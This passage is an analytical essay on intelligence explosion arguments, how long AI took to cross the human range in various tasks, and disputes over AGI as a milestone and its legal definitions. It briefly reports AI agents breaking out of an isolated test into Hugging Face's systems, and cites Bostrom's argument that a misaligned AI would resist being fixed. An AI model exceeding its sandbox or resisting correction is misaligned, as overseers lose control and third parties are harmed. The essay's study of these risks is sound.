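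Machine skills grow unevenly, which could make the step from human-level AI to superintelligence easier. A system that is typical at its weakest skill may be far better than typical at AI research, so it could help to improve its successors straight away. It could even start before it meets the typical-human standard, as Chalmers notes in passing. But if superintelligence means beating the best human at everything, the system would still have to go from typical to better than the best human in its weakest domain.

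### How far apart are typical and brilliant people?

*My Childhood Role Model* (Yudkowsky, 2008) places a mouse, a chimpanzee, a "village idiot" and Einstein all near the low end of a scale of intelligence that extends far beyond Einstein. Yudkowsky calls the everyday view parochial, because in it the range from the least intelligent person to Einstein seems to cover most of the scale.

AI Impacts' *Making or breaking a thinking machine* sets out and rejects an argument people sometimes make that AI will pass through the human range almost at once. The argument is that all human brains have nearly the same design, so the changes that turn an ordinary mind into a brilliant one must be small, and developers should be able to make them quickly.

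But people would differ in ability even if brains were very hard to improve. Every generation brings new harmful mutations, and some of them presumably affect thinking. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* points out that breaking a random part of a machine often makes it worse, but that doesn't mean adding a random part would make it better. A car with a blocked fuel line is almost identical to one that works, but that similarity is very weak evidence of how hard it would be to design a faster car.

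AI Impacts also gives some evidence that the human range is wide. In a 1957 study of scientific laboratories, the top researchers were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive. In one year of the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for university students, a third of the entrants scored zero and somebody scored 100. But these gaps reflect training and effort as well as ability. A tenfold difference in output also doesn't mean the better researcher's mind would take ten times as much work to build.

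Yudkowsky could also be right that the human range is a small part of the scale of intelligence even if AI takes decades to cross it. Oxford and London are almost the same point on a world map, but walking between them takes days. Chalmers's second premise depends more on how long AI takes to cross the human range than on how small that range is.

Several games have a long enough history to show how much time AI has needed to cross the range of human ability. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) starts with a program from 1957 that had an Elo rating of about 800, roughly a beginner's. (A player rated 300 above an opponent should score about 85 per cent of the points in their games.) In 2006 the program Rybka reached 2902, higher than any human rating up to 2020. Deep Blue had beaten the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but winning one match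 didn't prove that it was stronger overall.

The table adds results for Go from Grace (2020), *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*; for draughts from AI Impacts, *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts*; and for the video game StarCraft from Korzekwa (2020), *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*. The figures for naming objects in photographs come from AI Impacts (2020), *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet image classification*. The last two rows use the ARC-AGI results discussed earlier.

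| Task | Starting point | End point | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner, 1957 | Better than any human, 2006 | 49 |
| Draughts | Beginner, about 1956 | Close to the world champion, 1994 | About 38 |
| Go | Beginner, 1987 or earlier | Better than any human, 2017 | More than 30 |
| StarCraft | Beginner, 1998 | Strong professional, 2018 | About 21 |
| Naming objects in photographs | Untrained person, 2012 | Best trained person tested, 2015 | 3 |
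| ARC-AGI-2 puzzles | Far below the average person, August 2025 | Far above the average person, September 2026 | About 1 |
| ARC-AGI-3 games | Almost no success, March 2026 | Median player among those who finished, September 2026 | 0.5 |

Recent crossings look much faster, but they cover less of the human range. The photograph test's untrained level comes from five people, with a median of 81 per cent. Its trained level comes from the better of two annotators, who got 5.1 per cent wrong. Someone who practised naming photographs as seriously as Kasparov practised chess might do better. In the ARC-AGI rows, AI overtook typical or fairly successful players, and nobody knows how long it would have taken to overtake the best.

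The choice of end points can make the same history look fast or slow. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) notes that Go programs went from never having beaten a professional to dominating the world champion in six months. But progress from beginner to nearly professional level had already taken decades.

Most of the long crossings of the human range are in board games, so they may be a poor guide to general AI. Grace (2015), in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*, gives a reason why AI that worked more like a human mind might improve faster. She reports that doubling the hardware adds only 30 to 60 Elo points to a chess program, and roughly estimates that doubling a human brain would add about 300. The standard deviation of human brain size is about 10 per cent, so a doubling is about seven standard deviations. Brain size has a correlation of about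 one third with intelligence, which implies a gain of roughly two standard deviations in intelligence. The conversion to Elo points relies on one chess writer's guess. Each step is shaky, and a correlation among people doesn't show what would happen if someone enlarged a brain, but the estimate gives some idea of how different the two kinds of system could be.

Language models have so far spent years improving from roughly ordinary human performance towards that of the best humans, and Yudkowsky has acknowledged that he was wrong about how long this would take. Progress may have taken this long because models learn from text that people wrote, and the internet has plenty of ordinary reasoning to imitate but very little that shows how a great physicist thinks. If so, models might improve faster in domains such as mathematics, where they can practise on problems whose answers a computer can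 check.

This barely weakens Chalmers's second premise, because "soon afterwards" means within decades and even chess took only about five decades. It is much stronger evidence against the expectation that AI will go from typical human ability to better than everyone within days. However, all the crossings in the table depended mainly on human researchers, and future ones could be much faster if AI took over the research.

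### When does self-improvement speed up?

Suppose C is a system's capability, which starts at 1, and the system improves itself at the rate

dC/dt = kCᵖ

Here k sets the initial pace and p determines how much a more capable system speeds up further improvement. If p is 0, a more capable system improves itself no faster, so capability rises by the same amount every year. If p is 1, a system twice as capable improves twice as fast, so growth is exponential, like compound interest at a fixed rate.

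Dividing both sides by C gives the proportional growth rate, kCᵖ⁻¹, which falls as C grows if p is below 1 and rises if p is above 1. Each doubling takes 2¹⁻ᵖ times as long as the one before, which is 41 per cent longer at p = 0.5 and 29 per cent shorter at p = 1.5.

The table shows how many years the system needs to reach various multiples of its starting capability if its initial growth rate is 50 per cent a year (k = 0.5):

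| p | 2 times | 10 times | 100 times | 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 18 | 198 | 1,998 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 8.6 | 36 | 122 |
| 1 | 1.4 | 4.6 | 9.2 | 13.8 |
| 1.5 | 1.2 | 2.7 | 3.6 | 3.9 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 1.998 |

When p is above 1, capability becomes infinite after a finite time, four years at p = 1.5 and two years at p = 2. No real machine can have infinite capability, so the model must stop applying before then, but it could still apply for long enough for AI to reach superintelligence.

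The first doubling takes between one and two years in every row, even though the times to reach 1,000 differ by a factor of 1,000. We could therefore learn little about p from the early stages of self-improvement, especially if nobody could measure capability very accurately.

In a 1996 essay, Yudkowsky gave an argument, later quoted by Chalmers, that corresponds to p = 2. Computing speed doubles every two years of the researchers' own time, so once the researchers are AIs running on those computers, the next doublings take two years, one year, six months and so on. The total time approaches four years. Yudkowsky later marked the essay as obsolete and stopped endorsing the argument from hardware trends. The argument's weakness is its assumption that doubling the speed never gets harder.

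Chalmers's third premise needs a similar assumption, which he calls the proportionality thesis. Roughly, a given increase in intelligence must produce at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than the one that designed it, the 49th will be more than 100 times as intelligent as the original designers. But if the first generation gains 10 per cent, the next 5 per cent, the next 2.5 per cent, and so on, intelligence never rises more than about 21 per cent above where it started.

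Chalmers regards such diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind, but he replies that small differences in design ability can have enormous effects on the result. He says that Turing helped to design the computer, while an average person would have designed nothing important. This example shows that some inventions require a minimum level of ability, but not that the next inventions will keep getting easier for those who reach it. Turing's successors were also very clever and had computers to help them, but still found artificial intelligence extremely difficult.

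A teacher who heard Chalmers speak at Berkeley suggested a parallel argument: if we could train someone to teach better than anyone alive, that person could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Hardly anyone finds this convincing. Chalmers suggests that a teacher who is 10 per cent better may not produce pupils who teach 10 per cent better, and that the human brain eventually limits what any pupil can learn. AI developers have more room for improvement because they can change the machine's design as well as its education, but that doesn't establish proportional returns. Chalmers thinks his whole argument may depend on the assumption of proportional returns, which he calls the proportionality thesis, and he was mildly disappointed that none of his commentators concentrated on it.

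### What would the curve measure?

The model represents capability as a single number, but a system with a jagged profile has many different abilities. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* objects that intelligence can't grow exponentially unless systems can be placed in a linear order of intelligence. Even with such an order, the shape of the growth curve depends on the scale. If intelligence doubles every year on one scale, it rises by a constant amount each year on the logarithm of that scale. An optimist and a sceptic could therefore draw different curves for the same machines while agreeing on what the machines can do.

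Chalmers anticipates this objection and restates the argument without relying on the concept of intelligence. This version needs only an ability, such as programming, that helps to create systems with more of that ability and is connected to others people care about, such as scientific reasoning. If better programmers can build systems that are even better at programming, and can also build better scientists, both abilities will increase rapidly.

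This version is more persuasive because testers can measure programming and scientific ability. But its conclusion is less certain, because the argument must separately link programming to each of the other abilities. A system could excel at writing software but remain mediocre at settling family disputes, and superintelligence requires excellence in virtually all domains of interest. Chalmers replies that the system doesn't need the other abilities if it can build another system that has them. This helps only if it can check whether it has succeeded. It can run code to see whether it works, but would find it harder to check whether a mediator it had built was any good.

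### Thorstad's case against the growth assumptions

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2022) grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a meaningful idea and that machines may approach human level. He denies that their intelligence will then grow fast enough for long enough to exceed human intelligence by orders of magnitude.

Even exponential growth can be slow. Thorstad calculates that a thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years at 2 per cent a year, and twenty years with a doubling every two years. Many advocates of an intelligence explosion therefore assume that the growth rate itself keeps rising, as in the model when p is above 1. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches 1,000 times its starting level in 17.9 months, and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad thinks that claims of such unusual growth need unusually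 strong evidence, and that showing it is physically possible isn't enough.

He compares it to the growth of the human population, which rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. A model published in 1960 fitted the earlier growth with a curve that became infinite in 2026. Population growth slowed instead, and projections from 2019 show the total levelling off at around 11 billion by 2100. Even a long period of accelerating growth is weak evidence that the acceleration will continue.

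Thorstad's most important reason for expecting AI progress to slow down is that good ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easiest fish are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of inflation-adjusted research spending produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, the same amount produced less than one. Using AI to do the research might help for a while, but the remaining ideas would still be the harder ones to find.

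Thorstad also cites Moore's law, the tendency of the number of transistors on a chip to double about every two years. Research productivity fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, so companies had to spend far more on research to maintain that pace. He takes this as evidence that AI research will run into the same problem.

But falling research productivity doesn't slow progress if the amount of research rises fast enough, as it did in this case. Doubling every two years for 43 years means about 21.5 doublings. If the research needed to keep up this pace rose eighteenfold over the period, it rose by about 14 per cent with each doubling (18 to the power 1/21.5 is about 1.14). Suppose AI systems had done the research, and each doubling of capacity had also doubled the amount they did. Their research would have grown by 100 per cent with each doubling, when only 14 per cent was needed to keep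 up the pace, so progress would have accelerated.

On these assumptions, each doubling would have taken about 57 per cent as long as the one before, which corresponds to p = 1.8. Adding researchers usually has diminishing returns, as in Ord's estimates for groups of AI agents. Using his figures would raise the percentage to 68 to 76 and lower p to 1.4 to 1.6, but growth would still accelerate. Thorstad acknowledges that many models of an intelligence explosion already allow for falling research productivity.

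This calculation doesn't show that an intelligence explosion will happen, because it assumes that doubling computing capacity doubles research output. Chip designers' computers kept improving between 1971 and 2014, yet companies still needed far more research to keep chips improving at the same pace. The computers helped with calculations, but people still did the work that limited progress. The past productivity figures are therefore good evidence that helping researchers is not enough to cause an explosion, but only weak evidence against one once AI can replace them.

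Thorstad expects bottlenecks to limit progress too, since Amdahl's law applies to the steps of an algorithm as well as to groups of workers. AI research has steps that are hard to speed up, such as training runs and chip manufacturing. In the model, bottlenecks would make p fall as capability rises, so growth could accelerate for several doublings and then slow down. Developers might get around any one bottleneck, for example by designing experiments that need less computing, but an explosion requires them to keep doing so.

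Chalmers answers a related worry by saying that even a limited increase in intelligence, combined with a large increase in speed, would have some of the effects of an explosion. Thorstad partly agrees, accepting that falling research productivity may not seriously threaten progress that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. He disputes that intelligence will grow by several orders of magnitude, but Bostrom's definition of superintelligence doesn't require that much growth. AI could therefore become superintelligent without an explosion, perhaps after twenty or thirty years of steady work by people and machines.

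Most AI researchers in a 2016 survey led by Grace doubted a quick transition from human-level AI to superintelligence, but many took the basic feedback loop seriously. Thorstad notes that the median respondent gave a 10 per cent chance of superintelligence within two years of human-level AI. More than half thought a weaker version of the argument for an intelligence explosion had a more than 40 per cent chance of being correct.

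### Has AI started to speed up AI research?

Evidence from 2026 suggests that AI contributes to AI research but does not yet make that research accelerate on its own. Anthropic's index of AI's contribution to its research showed no sustained doubling of the pace of research. Cunningham and colleagues likewise concluded that the feedback loops in AI research were not yet strong enough to sustain themselves.

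AI can do a lot of the research without doubling its pace. If AI did a quarter of a laboratory's research instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, the laboratory would finish in three quarters of the time, making it a third faster. AI would have to do half the work instantly to double the pace, and nine tenths to make it ten times faster. If AI's share of the work rises steadily, the effect on the pace is therefore small at first and becomes large only when people have little left to do.

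For this reason, the absence of a doubling so far is only weak evidence against a later explosion, though it is better evidence that one has not already begun. In a self-sustaining loop, each improvement in AI would add enough research to produce the next at least as quickly, without more staff or a larger budget. To test for this, researchers would have to check whether each doubling takes less time than the last while staff and computing power stay constant. Otherwise, they could easily mistake the effects of hiring more engineers and buying more chips for AI improving itself.

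## Why is human level treated as the central concern, and should it be?

An intelligence explosion is one reason to watch for human-level AI, but other reasons would apply even if AI never improved itself. The four most common arguments each depend on a different kind of system.

### Jobs, research, control and irreversible mistakes

METR's *AGI*, a briefing from a research non-profit that measures AI capabilities, asks whether demand for human labour could survive an abundant supply of AI "workers". The worry behind this question can be set out as an argument:

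1. A general AI system could do nearly all intellectual work as well as the people who do it now.
2. If it also costs less, employers will tend to choose it.
3. People who lose one job can't easily move to another, because the same system can do that one too.
4. So demand for human labour could fall across the whole economy, not just in one trade.

The third premise makes generality important. A travel agent who lost her job to a booking website could become a bookkeeper, but not if the same software also keeps books. The argument requires a system as good as the typical practitioner of each job. METR sets a higher standard, defining AGI as AI that automates most non-physical work at expert level, including projects that take months. But it leaves the effect on wages open, because that also depends on regulation and on how quickly employers adopt AI.

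Confident forecasts about jobs can fail. According to the magazine Prospect, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton has withdrawn a prediction he made about radiologists, and the Mayo Clinic employs 55 per cent more of them than when he made it, even though it uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology. This is only weak evidence against the argument, because a program that reads scans does part of a radiologist's job, while the argument is about a system that could do all the intellectual parts.

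The argument about research comes from Good:

1. The pace of AI progress depends partly on how much research people can do.
2. An AI that could do the research itself could run as many copies at once.
3. So progress would no longer depend on the supply of human researchers.

This needs expert ability, but only in AI research and the skills that support it.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* gives the best-known argument about control:

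1. The fate of gorillas depends more on people than on gorillas, because people are more intelligent.
2. Machines could become much more intelligent than people.
3. So the fate of people could come to depend more on machines than on people.

This argument depends on superintelligence, because a machine that only equalled a typical person wouldn't have the advantage it describes. Karnofsky's version doesn't, because he thinks hundreds of millions of copies of an AI with roughly human ability could defeat humanity.

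Bostrom also argues that people may get only one chance:

1. People usually make a technology safe by building it, watching it fail and fixing it.
2. A sufficiently capable system with the wrong goals would stop people from fixing it, because the repair would keep it from achieving those goals.
3. So people have to get its goals right before they build it.

The second premise again requires something close to superintelligence, since engineers could presumably switch off a machine with the abilities of a typical adult. But a mistake can be permanent even if the AI doesn't resist, for example if a terrorist uses it to help make a virus, which nobody can recall.

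None of the four arguments gives special importance to the median adult. One participant in the discussion of *Taboo "human-level intelligence"*, an online post that recommends dropping the term, sees no reason why an AI should suddenly become more dangerous when it overtakes 50 per cent of humanity. That seems right. The best defence of the threshold is that reaching it would serve as a warning to prepare for later dangers. How useful that warning is depends on whether AI reaches human level before the dangers arise, and how long before.

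### The case that AGI is not a milestone

Kapoor and Narayanan (2025), in *AGI is not a milestone*, argue that no level of capability will have sudden effects. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, which was a sensible goal for the Manhattan Project because everyone could see when it worked and its use had immediate consequences. They think neither will be true of AGI, so if a company announced that it had built AGI, businesses and governments would have no reason to change their plans.

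Kapoor and Narayanan's economic argument distinguishes invention, innovation and diffusion. In an example from Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, a new language model is an invention, a legal research tool that uses it is an innovation, and diffusion happens when law firms adopt the tool. Only widespread adoption changes the economy. It requires firms to train staff and reorganise their work, and sometimes requires new laws. This took decades for electricity, computing and the internet. Kapoor and Narayanan expect it to take decades for AI too, and expect workers to move in the meantime to tasks that machines can't yet do.

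They apply the same reasoning to competition between countries. In 2025 they estimated that Chinese companies were at most 6 to 12 months behind American ones, a lead that matters little if adoption takes decades. President Trump took the opposite view in September 2026, saying "Whoever wins super intelligence wins," according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

On safety, Kapoor and Narayanan distinguish capability, the ability to solve specified tasks, from power, the ability to change one's surroundings. An AI's power depends on what people allow it to do. They point out that Amodei's description of "powerful AI" mixes the two. Proving a theorem is a capability, but an AI can order materials and direct experiments only if someone gives it the means. They conclude that people can keep even a very capable AI as a tool. They expect companies to have strong commercial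 reasons not to use AI without adequate oversight, and want regulation to strengthen those reasons where necessary.

The distinction also explains why Kapoor and Narayanan think every definition of AGI fails. People care about AGI because of its effects, but need to define it by features of the system. OpenAI's definition, which requires AI to outperform people at most economically valuable work, is about effects, so nobody can test it in a laboratory. For example, however capable an AI is, it can't do a medical researcher's whole job if society won't let it run large experiments on patients. Definitions based on benchmarks are easier to test, but they encourage developers to build systems that score well without being useful. Kapoor and Narayanan think people will be able to identify a system as AGI only in retrospect.

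They accepted that a more competent version of OpenAI's o3 model would meet some definitions. It would even be superhuman at chess, because it could download a chess program. But they expected it to fail badly at many real tasks, and noted that in 2025 nobody had released a useful AI agent for booking travel.

### Does slow adoption rule out a threshold?

*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) replies to a longer paper by the same two researchers, the Knight Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. The reply grants that they may be right about adoption, but argues that slow adoption reflects institutions, not the technology. A change could take fifty years and still be unlike any before it. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* gives an example of such a difference. If AI could replace people in much of what they do, society would have to debate whether the systems were conscious and whether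 it was acceptable to keep them as unpaid workers, questions that never came up with electricity.

Narayanan and Kapoor can accept much of this, because they count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies despite their enormous effects. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they call their thesis "a very weak claim", a view of how AI comes to affect society rather than a prediction of particular effects. But a claim that weak doesn't rule out a threshold. Even if AI's effects depend on adoption, some people may adopt it very quickly.

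AI companies are the most obvious example, because they can use a new system for research as soon as they finish training it, while a hospital may need years to approve it. Kapoor and Narayanan partly concede this point. They accept that AI might improve itself without limit and that this could have some sudden effects, so they consider early warning systems important. They add that definitions of AGI don't capture this ability, since AGI could exist long before or long after self-improving AI.

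Criminals can also adopt AI without going through a slow approval process. In Keep the Future Human, Aguirre imagines an organised crime syndicate using full AGI to hack, impersonate and blackmail thousands of victims at once, while the police automate much more slowly. If hospitals and courts took decades to adopt AI, the delay would not protect anyone from this, and could make it worse.

The dispute over power is harder to settle. *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that intelligence and power have always gone together. The most powerful people may not be the most intelligent, but they hire highly intelligent people, such as physicists. Kapoor and Narayanan could reply that employers still decide what those physicists are allowed to do.

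The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is a better objection. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test that was supposed to isolate them. Nobody at OpenAI had decided to give them that access. A system that is good at hacking can change what its environment allows, so people don't entirely decide how much power it has. Better isolation might have prevented this attack, but the more capable such a system is, the better its isolation has to be.

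Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that overtaking people will matter much in some domains. They think human forecasters are already near the limit of how well anyone can predict geopolitical events, because so much depends on chance, and they predict that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people. According to the reply, evidence is already falsifying this prediction, but the figures it gives don't show that. Language models had passed the median member of the public but were still about 20 per cent behind the best human forecasters, and even parity, projected for mid-2027, would be consistent with the prediction.

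Predicting protein structures is a stronger example for the reply. Human methods had levelled off at about 40 per cent accuracy before DeepMind's AlphaFold reached about 90. People had been far below the limit but could hardly have known it until a machine did better. Passing human level could matter a great deal in a domain like this.

### Danger without breadth

A burglar doesn't need to be a good cook. *Taboo “human-level intelligence”* makes the same point about AI, which could be dangerous without being a great composer or art historian. The argument is simple:

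1. Causing a particular harm requires only certain abilities.
2. An AI can have those abilities while falling below human level in many other domains.
3. So an AI can be dangerous before it meets the typical-human standard.

How long before human level a harm becomes possible depends on which abilities it requires. In the earlier example of ten skills that reach human level at equal intervals over eight years, a harm that needs only the first five becomes possible 4.4 years before the system has all ten. If it also needs the tenth, it becomes possible only once the system has that skill too. A plot that takes months may require a system to remember what it did last week, which AI still does badly. So a weak ability is reassuring only if the harm requires it and the AI has no other way to do the job.

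AI can often perform a task well without all the abilities a person would need for it. Go programs that could beat the world's best players turned out to have blind spots that amateurs could exploit, a weakness most people would have assumed a champion couldn't have. A hacking system might make up for poor judgement by trying ten thousand approaches.

Biology provides some evidence for the argument's second premise. METR, citing OpenAI's 2024 safety report on its o1 model, says that AI-written instructions for making chemical and biological weapons were rated better than experts' plans 72 per cent of the time. Models of that period were far below human level in several domains, such as long-term memory. The result shows that a system can compete with experts at one dangerous task long before it matches a typical human at everything else. It doesn't show that o1 could have helped anyone make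 a weapon, because a good plan doesn't make someone competent in a laboratory.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* describes biological weapons as the most concrete catastrophic risk and points out that they don't require an AI that acts on its own. A person with bad intentions can supply the goal and the patience, and do the physical work. This danger depends on what a person and an AI can do together, which comparing the AI with a typical human doesn't measure.

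### Thresholds that do other work

If different arguments depend on different abilities, it may be better to have several thresholds. Three are already in use, and the table compares them with the typical-human standard:

| Threshold | What it takes to cross it | When people could tell |
|---|---|---|
| Typical-human standard | At least typical performance in nearly all intellectual domains | After testing a long list of domains |
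| Transformative AI | Social change comparable to the Industrial Revolution | Probably years after the system's release |
| Automation of AI research | AI that can do AI researchers' work | During use, from a company's own records |
| A danger level in a company's safety framework | A specified ability to cause serious harm | Before release, if the tests are good enough |

Transformative AI is the most useful of these for historians and economists because it is defined only by its effect, regardless of whether the system is general or resembles a person. But nobody can test a new model for it.

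It can also be hard to choose which effects to use as a standard. METR notes that some people define AGI by its economic results, such as world economic growth of 10 per cent a year. But Kapoor and Narayanan point out that annual growth in the Industrial Revolution averaged below 3 per cent. The Industrial Revolution would therefore fail the 10 per cent test, even though the idea of transformative AI is modelled on it.

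For anyone worried about an intelligence explosion, automation of AI research is a better warning sign than AGI, because it is the ability that would cause one. METR says systems short of AGI may be able to automate much of this research. Companies could therefore reach that point before AGI, and people waiting for an announcement of AGI would notice too late. Outsiders also depend on the companies to disclose how much research their systems are doing.

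GPT-6 Astra shows how useful a specific danger level can be. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI placed it at the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest in the company's safety framework. In the 2025 version of the framework, this means roughly that a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. On 3 September, Brockman suggested that Astra might be AGI, which is still disputed. OpenAI didn't need to settle that question to decide that the public version should refuse advanced hacking requests, because Astra can be dangerous to a power station's computers whether or not it can remember what it learned last month.

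Danger levels have their own weaknesses. Companies write them and usually decide for themselves when a model has reached one. The levels also cover only dangers that somebody has thought of. A system with very broad abilities might cause harm in a way that no framework mentions, so there is a case for also keeping a general threshold that prompts a search for new dangers.

### Should AGI be the field's goal?

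Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2025) argue that AI researchers should stop treating AGI as their guiding goal. One of their concerns is that people who use the term can seem to agree on a goal when they don't. A laboratory trying to reproduce human learning and a company trying to automate office work may both say they are building AGI, but a breakthrough for one could be useless to the other. Goldfeder and colleagues wanted to replace AGI with a more ambitious goal, whereas Blili-Hamelin and colleagues would prefer the field to pursue many goals and state each one precisely.

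A vague goal can be harmless. "Curing cancer" covers hundreds of diseases, and medical researchers still run trials of particular drugs for particular tumours. The objection to vagueness is strongest when people use AGI instead of a specific goal, for example when a company asks for money to reach it without saying what the finished system would do. If the company can choose the definition later, investors can't tell whether it has succeeded.

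### Missions and contracts

METR lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and DeepSeek among the companies that have said they intend to build AGI. Kapoor and Narayanan think such promises may account for part of these companies' valuations, which gives their leaders a strong incentive to declare that some future system is AGI.

OpenAI's contract with Microsoft included a definition of AGI. According to a 2024 report that METR cites, the companies defined AGI as AI that generated $100 billion in profits. Aguirre gives the figure as $100 billion in revenue and calls the definition "rather more mercenary than highbrow". The difference matters because a company that took in $100 billion and spent $110 billion would meet the revenue condition while losing money.

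Profits are a poor measure of intelligence, although accountants can at least check them, which no one can do for "most economically valuable work". A very popular narrow product could earn $100 billion, while a system that surpassed everyone at everything might earn nothing if a competitor gave away something just as good. Under the companies' revised agreement of October 2025, an expert panel would judge the system's abilities instead, but it would first need a definition, and the choice of experts could decide the result. Hendrycks and Agüera y Arcas, for example, would probably have given different verdicts on GPT-5.

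### "Super intelligence" by executive order

Governments have adopted the vocabulary too. On 29 September 2026, Trump signed an order directing federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence". Croxton (2026) notes in *'Super Intelligence'* that the new name was already a technical term with its own meaning.

The order defines "Super Intelligence" differently from Bostrom, as whatever US law already calls artificial intelligence. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* summarises the legal definition as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of goals that people set. Trump used the same definition for "artificial intelligence" in a January 2025 order, printed in the Federal Register (2025). The later order changes only the name, so a federal report could now count a program that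 recommends films as super intelligence.

This may be temporary. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that the president's science adviser had until late November 2026 to propose a new legal definition, and that the order doesn't require anyone to publish the proposal. Only Congress could put the new definition into law.

On the day he signed the order, Trump also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The order doesn't mention the accord, and its definition applies only to the order, so it doesn't settle what the word means in the accord. This may not matter much in practice, because the accord's commitments concern "frontier models", the most advanced ones, and require no finding that a model is superintelligent or even human-level. Companies are to monitor their models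 for specific dangers, including cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and to appoint internal and external auditors and a board committee to check the controls. The accord is voluntary, so in substance it resembles the companies' own safety frameworks with additional oversight.

In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed banning superintelligence altogether, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). An executive order can't change the meaning of a statute, so Trump's new terminology wouldn't extend their bill to film recommendations. But it could easily confuse a voter who reads about both the bill and the order.

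Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that the bill would also pause work on systems whose training uses more than 10²⁵ operations, until the government has a process for reviewing them. This limit avoids having to define human-level intelligence. Developers know roughly how much computing they plan to use, so they can tell before training whether the pause applies, even though nobody yet knows what the system will be able to do. But the limit doesn't directly measure capability. As training methods improve, developers will be able to build more capable systems with the same amount of computing, so a system just below the limit in 2030 could be far more dangerous than one just above it today.
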